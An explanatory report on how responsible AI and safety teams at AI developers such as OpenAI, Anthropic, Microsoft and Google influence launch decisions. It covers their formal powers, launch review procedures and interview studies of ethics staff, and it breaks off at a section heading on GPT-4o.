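# Responsible AI teams inside frontier AI labs: how they influence leadership and why their campaigns stall

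## What responsible AI teams are and where they sit in a company

A responsible AI team is a group of employees at an AI developer whose job is to identify and reduce the harm that the company's systems may do. These teams go by many names, including ethics, responsible innovation, trust and safety, alignment and preparedness. The best-known ones work at frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

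Responsible AI teams rarely own a product. A product team builds and launches a model or service, and the company judges the team by that launch. Leadership, meaning the executives and directors who can approve, delay or cancel a launch or contract, makes the final decision. So a responsible AI team gets most of its results by changing other people's decisions. Sometimes a conversation is enough. When it isn't, staff may mount a campaign, a sustained effort to get leadership to adopt, change or drop a decision, but many campaigns stall.

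Responsible AI is a young occupation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in it. The search began at 2018, when, by the paper's account, most technology companies became active in the field, and it found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Over that time the work became more professional and routine, but training and organisational support did not keep up.

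### What the staff do all week

*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2023) gives the fullest list of jobs, based on 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviews with 14 people who do this work. It sorts the work into seven occupations. Engineers build tools that monitor systems for problems such as bias. Data scientists score models against measures of fairness and transparency. Some researchers run a technical agenda, while others study company policy and carry out impact assessments. Policy analysts interpret rules and put them into practice, managers bring responsible practices into product development, and directors set the direction for the whole company.

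The skills that Rismani and Moon list for managers are business acumen, stakeholder engagement and the management of priorities. For directors they add relationship building. These are a diplomat's skills, and they fit a job in which other people make the decisions. (The postings came from many industries, so they describe the occupation at large better than they describe a frontier lab.)

Responsible AI teams at frontier labs spend much of the week finding out what a new model can do. They run standard tests, try to provoke harmful behaviour by attacking the model themselves (known as red-teaming), and write up the results. OpenAI uses two main documents. The Capabilities Report covers whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and the Safeguards Report covers whether its protections are good enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal specialists draft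 a Risk Report and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report must state what risk remains after the safeguards and whether the benefits justify it.

Both companies then hold a launch review, which a model or product must pass before release. Someone from the safety side presents the evidence and advises the executives who decide.

The work continues after launch. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety" teams that write the rules for customers, watch how people use the models, act against those who break the rules, and pass what they learn to colleagues working on the next model.

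### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

Some of these employees work on unfair treatment, loss of privacy, and misuse such as fraud or harassment. Others work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, defines catastrophic risk to include the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Rismani and Moon list AI ethics and AI safety as separate communities of research and practice, and a person hired from one may know few people in the other.

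Inside a company, though, both groups lobby the same executives, often about the same launch date. A harm can also move from one group's area to the other's while the harm itself stays much the same. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion by AI from its Preparedness Framework, which governs its catastrophic-risk work, and left it to its usage policies and misuse investigations. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattack and loss of control.

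Catastrophic-risk staff draw much of their influence from a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Staff who work on fairness usually have nothing so specific. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A screening tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants for years would probably fail two or three of those tests. The formal powers described below therefore apply to a fairly narrow range of harms, and someone with a complaint about any other harm has to rely on persuasion.

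### Four places to put a team

A company can gather its responsible AI specialists in a central team that serves the whole company. Because the team sees all the products, it can notice when two modest risks add up to a large one, and its manager does not depend on any single launch. But the team works at a distance from each project and hears about it only when somebody tells it, which may be after the launch date is set.

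The alternative is embedded staff, specialists placed inside product or research teams. They attend planning meetings and know the engineers, so they hear about a problem while it is still easy to fix, but they usually report to the person who wants to ship.

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which of these a company has. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin complained that no single team now had an overview of the risks. OpenAI, which Constantin had not asked for comment before publication, replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to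 Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. If Jain has the time and staff to combine their work, the loss may be small.

A third home for these teams is the research organisation. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions on models, products and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). This is the argument for embedding,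 applied to a whole department. Safety staff who join when training begins can change the model, rather than only object to it at the end. But the arrangement makes safety less independent, because the executive who must raise concerns is now also responsible for the research that those concerns would interrupt.

Finally, a responsible AI team can sit in the legal or policy office. Executives listen to lawyers, who can point to a fine or a lawsuit. At OpenAI, the legal department runs the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework* and determines which updates are required. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and several others may propose changes. The weakness of placing the team here is that a legal office tends to do only what the law requires. OpenAI describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a way to meet "baseline legal requirements"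 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

Large companies mix these positions. Microsoft set up a central Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write rules for the whole company, and its product groups had their own specialists. Meta moved most of a central responsible AI team into its generative AI product group in late 2023. In 2025, Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group co-chaired by two senior managers. These examples may not reflect reporting lines at the end of 2026.

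### From advice to veto

A team's place in the company affects what it hears, and its ability to act on that information depends on its formal powers, which are roughly as follows.

1. The team may advise, and leadership may ignore the advice.
2. It may require documents, so that a launch cannot go ahead until a test result or risk report exists.
3. It may escalate, which means taking a disagreement to a more senior person or body for a decision.
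4. It may hold a share in the approval, so that the launch needs its signature along with someone else's.
5. It may hold a veto, the power to stop a launch or contract without anyone else's agreement.

OpenAI's main review body, the Safety Advisory Group, has little formal power over deployment. After reviewing the evidence on a model, it can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It has committed to keeping its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under OpenAI's framework. The group therefore has little power to delay a release by requesting more tests, because leadership can choose not to wait for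 them. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

A company can defend this arrangement on the grounds that one named person is responsible and a committee can't block a product by failing to meet. OpenAI's board also provides a check above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, demand reports and delay a release, and the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's directors therefore have a veto, but the people who ran the tests do not.

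Anthropic's arrangement is a rung or two higher. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and oversees whether the work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on a Risk Report. The procedure for Risk Reports has no rule for what happens when the two disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto. That also depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. A founder has the advantage of being hard to overrule, but also shares the company's commercial hopes.

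The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can elect directors, rank above them. Both normally receive the Risk Report after it is approved. Anthropic needs their explicit consent when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own risk is small next to the risk from rival systems. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

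| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups and posts | Safety Advisory Group; safety teams under Saachi Jain, with separate leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Responsible Scaling Officer; specialists who draft Risk Reports |
| Reporting line | Jain reports to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety | The policy's governance rules assign duties to the officer and give no reporting line for the teams |
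| Power over a launch | Recommend, or ask for more tests; no power to hold up a decision | The officer approves jointly with the chief executive |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the officer |
| Check from above | Board may reverse the decision | Board and Trust must consent in some cases |

The reporting line in the OpenAI column comes from July 2026 press accounts, including Gizmodo's, and the company's August statement. The powers come from the April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using that framework's thresholds in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so these powers and thresholds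 may change.

Ordinary employees have some powers too, mostly on the third rung. OpenAI staff can report suspected breaches of the framework and request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's written policy goes further. Staff can report anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports must be someone who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, substantiated or not. At least 200 employees see the final Risk Report without redactions, which would make it awkward for leadership to publish something misleading.

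### When the policy and the practice part company

All of this describes rules, and a company may not follow them. Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does "decoupling". The term comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. A school or hospital with the right offices and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and support. But the procedures often interfere with daily work, so organisations keep them in place, avoid checking closely whether the work follows them, and trust staff to do their jobs.

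A lab could set up a review committee in good faith, staff it with able people, and still launch every product on the date it had already planned.

Decoupling is also easy to confuse with ordinary learning. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of places where it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and said the delay had improved the tests. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, though a critic could say it was changing the policy to fit the practice. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing the missed deadline.

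### Why influence is hard to see

A responsible AI team has influence when leadership makes a different decision than it would have made without the team. This is hard to show because companies seldom write down what leadership would otherwise have done. How often leadership follows the team's advice is a poor measure, since a team that only recommends launches the chief executive already wanted can have all its advice followed without changing any decision.

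The public hears more about responsible AI teams' losses than their wins. A team that loses an argument may resign, which makes the news. When it wins, a feature is dropped or a launch slips by two weeks without outsiders noticing. Some of the strongest influence may leave no trace even inside the company, as when a product manager drops an idea because they know the safety staff would object.

OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory group's recommendations and reasoning internally. The framework's list of what the company will publish includes the tests and its reasons for deploying a model, but not the group's advice. Outsiders therefore can't count how often leadership overruled the group.

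The remaining evidence comes from people who left. Fortune (2024) reported two of the best-known cases, both from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who resigned as a leader of its research on controlling very powerful AI, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI remained. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up". Former employees have inside knowledge and can speak more freely than colleagues who still work there, but they are also, almost by definition, the ones who lost their arguments. Those who stayed may have won some of theirs, or may have been more patient.

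Departures are ambiguous evidence. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety and chief futurist had left, which could mean safety staff were losing ground. But the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same period, and one of Axios's unnamed sources described a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing what each person had asked for and failed to get.

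Academic research offers limited evidence of these teams' influence. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show what staff try and what frustrates them, but an employee who says "we got the launch changed" may be wrong about why it changed. Better evidence would be dated documents showing that a launch plan changed after a written objection, with no scandal, lawsuit or rival's announcement in between to explain the change.

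## How ethics staff win changes from product teams without authority

Suppose a company is about to launch a tool that ranks job applicants, and someone on its responsible AI team wants to test it for bias by checking whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. No rule requires the test. The product team would have to hand over the model, lend an engineer and perhaps move the launch date, and it can refuse.

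Three interview studies show how ethics staff's requests to product teams tend to go. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Responsible AI was barely established as a job at the time. Of the 26, 14 worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official role. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of them current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers who worked close to products at eight firms between February and July 2023. They asked whether the ethics work had changed what the companies shipped.

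All three research groups used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of questions but can follow up on interesting answers, and then sorted the answers into themes. None of them followed a single request from start to finish, so the account below combines many people's experiences.

Ali and colleagues call a worker who makes such a request without authority, and so must win each change by persuasion, an ethics entrepreneur. They adapted the term from "institutional entrepreneur", which sociologists use for someone who gets an organisation to take up a new practice. Ethics entrepreneurs appear where there is decoupling, because when a company publishes principles without giving anyone the power to apply them, its staff have to persuade product teams one at a time.

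### Hearing about the launch

The ethics worker first has to find out that the applicant tool exists, and the product team often has no duty to tell them. At the firms Ahlawat and colleagues studied, staff kept track of new products largely through personal contacts. One researcher, an early hire on a new ethics team, said the team relied on "folk knowledge" to decide which systems to audit. A product manager on another team said release dates were sometimes secret.

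Product teams may not know that their company has ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but if it is at all typical, many products launch without an ethics test because nobody knew whom to ask.

Timing also matters. While a tool is still an idea, an ethics worker can suggest different training data or not using AI for the job at all. Several interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them this early. But teams often called them after engineers had trained the model, when almost any suggestion meant a delay.

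Some managers see no reason to consult ethics staff. A director at a large firm told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team. He had a point, since a small team can't audit every product and each product group had its own standards and launch checks. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

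### Getting the model, the data and an engineer

The ethics worker needs access to the model to run the test. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams would not provide a connection to the model that matched the live product, so the only way to audit it was to scrape its outputs with scripts. Documentation was often poor. In some cases the original developers had left and nobody who remained understood the whole system.

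A bias test also requires a way to tell which group each person belongs to. Companies often lack data on race or similar traits, or can use it only in limited ways. Staff instead used stand-ins such as language, region and postcode. One team at a social media company stopped comparing groups and measured how unequal individual users' experiences were, hoping that reducing this inequality would also narrow the gaps between groups.

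If the training data is the problem, fixing it means paying for new data or new labels. Product managers control much of this money and decide whether engineers have time to help. Some of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had to ask product teams to pay for the work from their own project budgets.

An executive or manager who sponsors the request can solve most of these problems quickly. Participants at several firms told Ahlawat and colleagues that particular leaders had found them staff and money and sided with them in arguments over a release. But sponsors also take a risk, and a former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would stand up for a team that was getting in the way of someone's launch.

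Without a sponsor, ethics staff depend on the goodwill of product teams. The teams that worked with them tended to have a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare, and some ethics staff gave up on teams that showed no interest. This is a sensible use of their time, but it probably means that the products tested for bias are mostly those built by people who already worry about it.

### From a test result to a changed product

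Even if the test goes ahead and shows that the tool wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, the product team may not act on the result. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem takes little effort from the product team, but fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying the launch. At one company, the ethics team had built a fairness measure into the system that engineers use to compare versions of a product. An engineer there said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

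Engineers often want to know what score they have to reach. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled engineers asking whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, because there was no legal standard and the right number depended on what the company meant by fair. The question is reasonable, because a product manager who agrees to make a tool "fairer" without a target can't tell when the work is done.

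The test result must also compete with the company's main target, or "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his team had to show that leaving the AI unrestricted would cost more than restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Ethics staff have won some changes at companies with an established release process. Product teams there made essential changes before launch, and the two sides agreed to spread fixes that needed more time over later releases. This can be a fair compromise if someone checks that the later releases include those fixes.

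Product teams accept other requests only in part. At one firm studied by Ahlawat and colleagues, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product the firm was preparing, because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the capability as an exciting feature to sell. After some back and forth, it kept the feature unchanged but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

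A product team can also choose a quick patch over a real repair. Before public demonstrations of its most important new products, one company blocked a list of words across the whole business, which broke other systems. An applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose this kind of "band-aid" nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved.

In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Sanna Ali, who led the 2023 study, describes several reasons requests fail. The product team may decline to work with the ethics team. It may ask for advice so late that there is time for only a few fixes. It may believe that fairness will reduce user engagement. Or the manager in charge may refuse the ethics team's request for a delay. In the worst case that Ahlawat and colleagues report, a scientist brought in to help with a major launch was told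 "You have 3 months before we ship" and that the findings would make no difference. This happened at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Some ethics staff think product managers should have the last word. One scientist was frustrated by the compromises but thought this was "the right way for it to be done", since a product also has to benefit its users and be affordable to run. Another participant supported a decision to release a new technology clearly labelled as experimental, because users would then expect mistakes.

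Many participants admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. So the person who asked for the bias test may not know why the request succeeded or failed.

### Making the request harder to refuse

The most basic tactic ethics staff use is to build relationships with product teams. A man who worked in trust and safety told Ali and colleagues that he would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented results. Another worker in the field said she had to message engineers to get anything done but couldn't message them too often. Relationships are hard to rely on because companies keep moving people around. For example, the intern at the engagement-driven company had three bosses in three months.

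Staff also teach colleagues about fairness and translate ideas about it for them, which Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) call "bridging". Their paper, *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, draws on interviews and workshops with 23 people from 17 companies who had worked on fairness. One user-experience designer ran workshops with a deck of question cards to get colleagues talking about how a product might treat people unfairly. A product manager added examples from the team's product to the company's abstract fairness guidelines. An engineer at a start-up, tired of answering the same questions, wrote a crash course in her spare time, which later became standard material for new employees.

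Teaching can change what engineers notice, but it doesn't give them time to act on it. "Piggybacking" is meant to solve that problem by attaching the ethics check to something the product team already has to do. A data scientist in the same study had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. But the company required every product team to answer ten privacy questions before launching an AI feature. The data scientist allied with the privacy team and added some fairness questions to its form. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in, because they couldn't launch without it. People from other teams then got in touch and offered to work on fairness.

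This is probably the cleverest tactic in the literature, but it has limits. Everyone in the study who used it with privacy reviews worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a small firm may have no mandatory privacy form to use. The data scientist also doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leadership to fund fairness work in its own right. Even when a product team fills in the form, it may not fix the problems. Ali warned Stanford HAI that even a dedicated ethics form can become a box-ticking exercise, where a product team marks the steps it was willing to take anyway and skips the hard questions.

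Ethics staff can also fit in by using numbers. One product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and marked them down if they had no fairness analysis, reasoning that "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". The people who used such scores often distrusted them. One said they were a poor measure of the harm a product might do and left out much of what mattered about fairness.

Many ethics workers avoid the word "ethics". One told Ali and colleagues that she picks up each team's jargon, rarely mentions fairness, and says she is there to help make a better product. For the applicant tool, this would mean telling the product manager that the tool overlooks good candidates, which is true and which customers would pay to fix. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used this approach only as a tactic, while others believed that an ethical product is one that works equally well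 for everyone.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that citing regulation was the most effective way to get product teams to act. One participant recommended using the legal department "as the arbitrator", because one lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. Regulation turns a vague future harm into the risk of a fine or a lawsuit, which the company already knows how to weigh.

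When ethics staff have no law to cite, they may be able to point to the risk of a scandal. Some of the people who spoke to Rakova and colleagues asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. One took screenshots of a system's worst outputs and sent them to key colleagues. During an actual crisis, ethics staff may briefly get the control they otherwise lack. They lose it when the crisis passes, but the changes made during it can last. At one of the firms Ahlawat studied, an engineer developed a tool for high-risk periods such as elections that distinguished between kinds of sensitive content, and it grew into a broader project.

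### Minimum viable ethics

These tactics work best for problems that a company already has some reason to fix. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can usefully release. This narrow kind of ethics work deals with legal compliance, product quality and public relations crises, and has little power over other harms.

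A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carries no legal risk in the near or medium term, and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". If the applicant tool is biased against older people, the ethics worker has a strong argument, because that bias may break employment law. A bias against people who spent years caring for a sick parent may break no law. If those people are also few, correcting the bias will hardly change the tool's overall accuracy, so the ethics worker can't argue from product quality either.

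In one case from the interviews, an engineer wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because so little content would not affect its main targets. In another, a team worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the company moved the team to legal compliance. One member felt that the team now served the business and its regulators rather than the people who would use the products.

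Sometimes the narrow agenda itself does harm. A company worried about offensive outputs can block terms for particular identities. This lowers the company's risk, but the people those terms describe disappear from the product.

Minimum viable ethics still helps people, such as an older applicant who gets an interview because the company feared a lawsuit. Product teams also know things about cost and usefulness that ethics staff may not, so they may sometimes be right to reject a request on those grounds.

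More worryingly, staff learn which requests will be refused and stop making them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that participants narrowed their requests in advance because they expected a particular answer.

### What the work costs the people who do it

Persuasion takes time, and companies seldom reward it. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they struggled to explain the work in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate models about to launch. In several cases the company created a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias.

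Some interviewees described problems with stress, and the researchers noticed that people's voices changed when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews, though the study had no comparison group.

The trust and safety worker who looked for influential colleagues had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, and he left it because of the pressure. If a problem appeared just before a launch, he would be the one who had to raise the alarm, without any protection. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and some of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

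Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who may feel obliged to speak up because they have experienced discrimination themselves. An engineer in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues said that, as a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness mattered. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also reports greater strain among women and racial minorities whose teams expected them to represent inclusive views that nobody else in the room held.

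Job security was poor too. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after being interviewed. One company laid off a senior AI ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work.

### What leadership listens to

More than 120 of the 161 studies in a 2026 review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That count doesn't measure how often companies turn down requests. The review covers work from 2019 to 2025, and the complaint shows no sign of fading. The review also links understaffing to burnout, because people keep stretching beyond their formal roles to get the work done.

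Responsible AI work has become more formal since 2023. Earlier studies describe fairness testing as usually improvised, with some developers finding bias by accident. More recent studies describe dedicated roles, regular testing procedures and teams that look for bias while they are still defining the problem. Some employees' performance targets now include the quality of their documentation.

These two findings are compatible because a company can hire a fairness specialist and give them a standard procedure, but still leave too little time to use it. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that tight deadlines limited them to surface-level tests. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, 2025) reports a similar pattern from 26 interviews across 23 countries. Interviewees knew about fairness, but practice was inconsistent and other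 goals often took priority.

From what practitioners reported, Deng and colleagues drew four arguments that may persuade leadership to give more support:

- The work can take less effort. Tests can run inside the tools that engineers already use, with guidance on what to do about a bad result.
- It pays off in the long run, by keeping customers' trust, protecting the company's reputation and reducing later legal costs.
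- Customers want it. In two recent studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it.
- Regulators require it, or soon will. Even a law that is not yet in force can justify a budget.

Making a change easier removes an objection, but it doesn't give leadership a reason to act. Customer demand works only when customers are at risk themselves or care about the people who are. Employers buy the applicant tool. The applicants it wrongly rejects aren't its customers and will probably never know that it made a mistake.

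The argument that fairness is profitable is popular with staff, but Deng and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily. Some of the studies they reviewed describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. Many practitioners expected the argument to produce surface-level compliance. Staff who have agreed that fairness matters because it makes money also have no reply when somebody shows that it is unprofitable in a particular case.

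Nobody has properly tested which of the four arguments works best. The review draws on many interviews and hardly any experiments, so its list mostly records what staff believe has worked. The people interviewed also tend to be enthusiasts. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) raises the question of whether methods designed around motivated advocates of responsible AI (RAI) work on colleagues who are not already interested. The reviewers are also close to their subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers of the kind they reviewed.

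It is also unclear how far these findings apply to frontier labs. The three main interview studies do not name the participants' employers, and few participants in the wider literature are known to work at such labs. The review's search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies it found concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the labs researchers still need to study.

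Even the bias test would be different at a frontier lab, because the lab sells a general model and another company may build the applicant tool on top of it. The lab may never see the applicants' data, and the other company may know little about how the lab trained the model. An ethics worker at either company would then need help from a product team at the other, where they have even less authority than at their own.

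## Launch reviews and who can stop a release

The tool for ranking job applicants could launch without a bias test because no rule required one. A launch review adds such a rule. A product team or its testers file a report, specialists assess it, and an executive decides, though a board can sometimes reverse the decision. The large developers' procedures look similar on paper, but they differ in whether anyone has to follow the specialists' conclusion.

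### Microsoft and Google: reviewing the use

Microsoft's review starts from a system's purpose. Under the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, a team that wants to build or sell a system must report it as a "sensitive use" if the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The applicant tool would qualify on the first ground. Specialists in the central Office of Responsible AI assess the report and set conditions, such as limits on which customers may buy the system. The hardest cases go to senior executives.

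In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 900 of these reports since 2019, including nearly 300 in 2023. The office's conditions are stronger than advice because the product team has to meet them. But the count covers cases received, so it doesn't measure how often the office refused a project or an executive relaxed its conditions.

Google built its review around the AI Principles it published in 2018. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, described the structure that December, by which time Google had completed more than 100 reviews. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, and senior experts from across the company advised. A council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases and didn't have to follow the specialists' view.

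Google's reviewers used to have a list of applications the company had promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. To object to a project, a reviewer only had to show that it fell under one of the list's headings. Google removed the list in February 2025. Its principles now call for "appropriate human oversight," due diligence, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A reviewer who objects to a surveillance contract has to argue that it fails this test, which is a much easier argument for a sales team to win.

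### OpenAI and Anthropic: reviewing the model

OpenAI and Anthropic focus on what a model can do, regardless of who the customer is. OpenAI's chief executive does not have to follow the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a launch, but some of the more detailed rules matter a lot in a dispute.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests for every covered model, with warning scores that staff set in advance. The advisory group reviews the results and can recommend a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a laboratory study. A score above the warning level isn't decisive, since the group also considers how good the tests were. The group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power matters because a product team that can describe its launch as a minor update may avoid the review altogether.

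The framework has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for a Critical model, the guideline is to "halt further development". OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk had not meaningfully risen, and stay more protective than the rival.

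OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is worded more strictly. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that reasoning. But the document relies on the Preparedness Framework for who decides, so the chief executive still judges whether the rule permits the launch. The written justification may matter more than the rule, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, and a state lawyer would probably ask for the justification first.

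At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the launch decision with the chief executive. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, so an officer who wants to refuse a launch now has a less firm rule to cite.

| Procedure | Who files | Who assesses | Who decides | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Product or sales team | Office of Responsible AI | The office, or senior executives in hard cases | Senior executives |
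| Google, AI Principles (as described in 2018) | Product or sales team | Responsible innovation team, senior experts | Reviewers, or the executive council in hard cases | Executive council |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Staff who run the tests | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Internal specialists | Colleagues who check the Risk Report | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Board; the Trust must also consent in some cases |

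### The GPT-4 test in India

In the earliest well-known failure, the safety review may never have happened. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new OpenAI models before either company released them to the public. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased.

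Roose's source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had heard that Microsoft didn't have the joint board's approval. By his account, the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

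Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, so that denial deserved some weight. But Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later gave a similar account from the directors' side in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Hagey's account, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee told one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence of the approvals and found it for only one of the three.

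The two accounts may share sources, but together they make it more likely than not that the test bypassed the board. Neither company has published what the board's members thought of the model, and if they hadn't heard about the test, they couldn't have objected to it. The product team had to start the procedure, much as ethics staff depend on product managers to tell them about a launch.

### One week for GPT-4o

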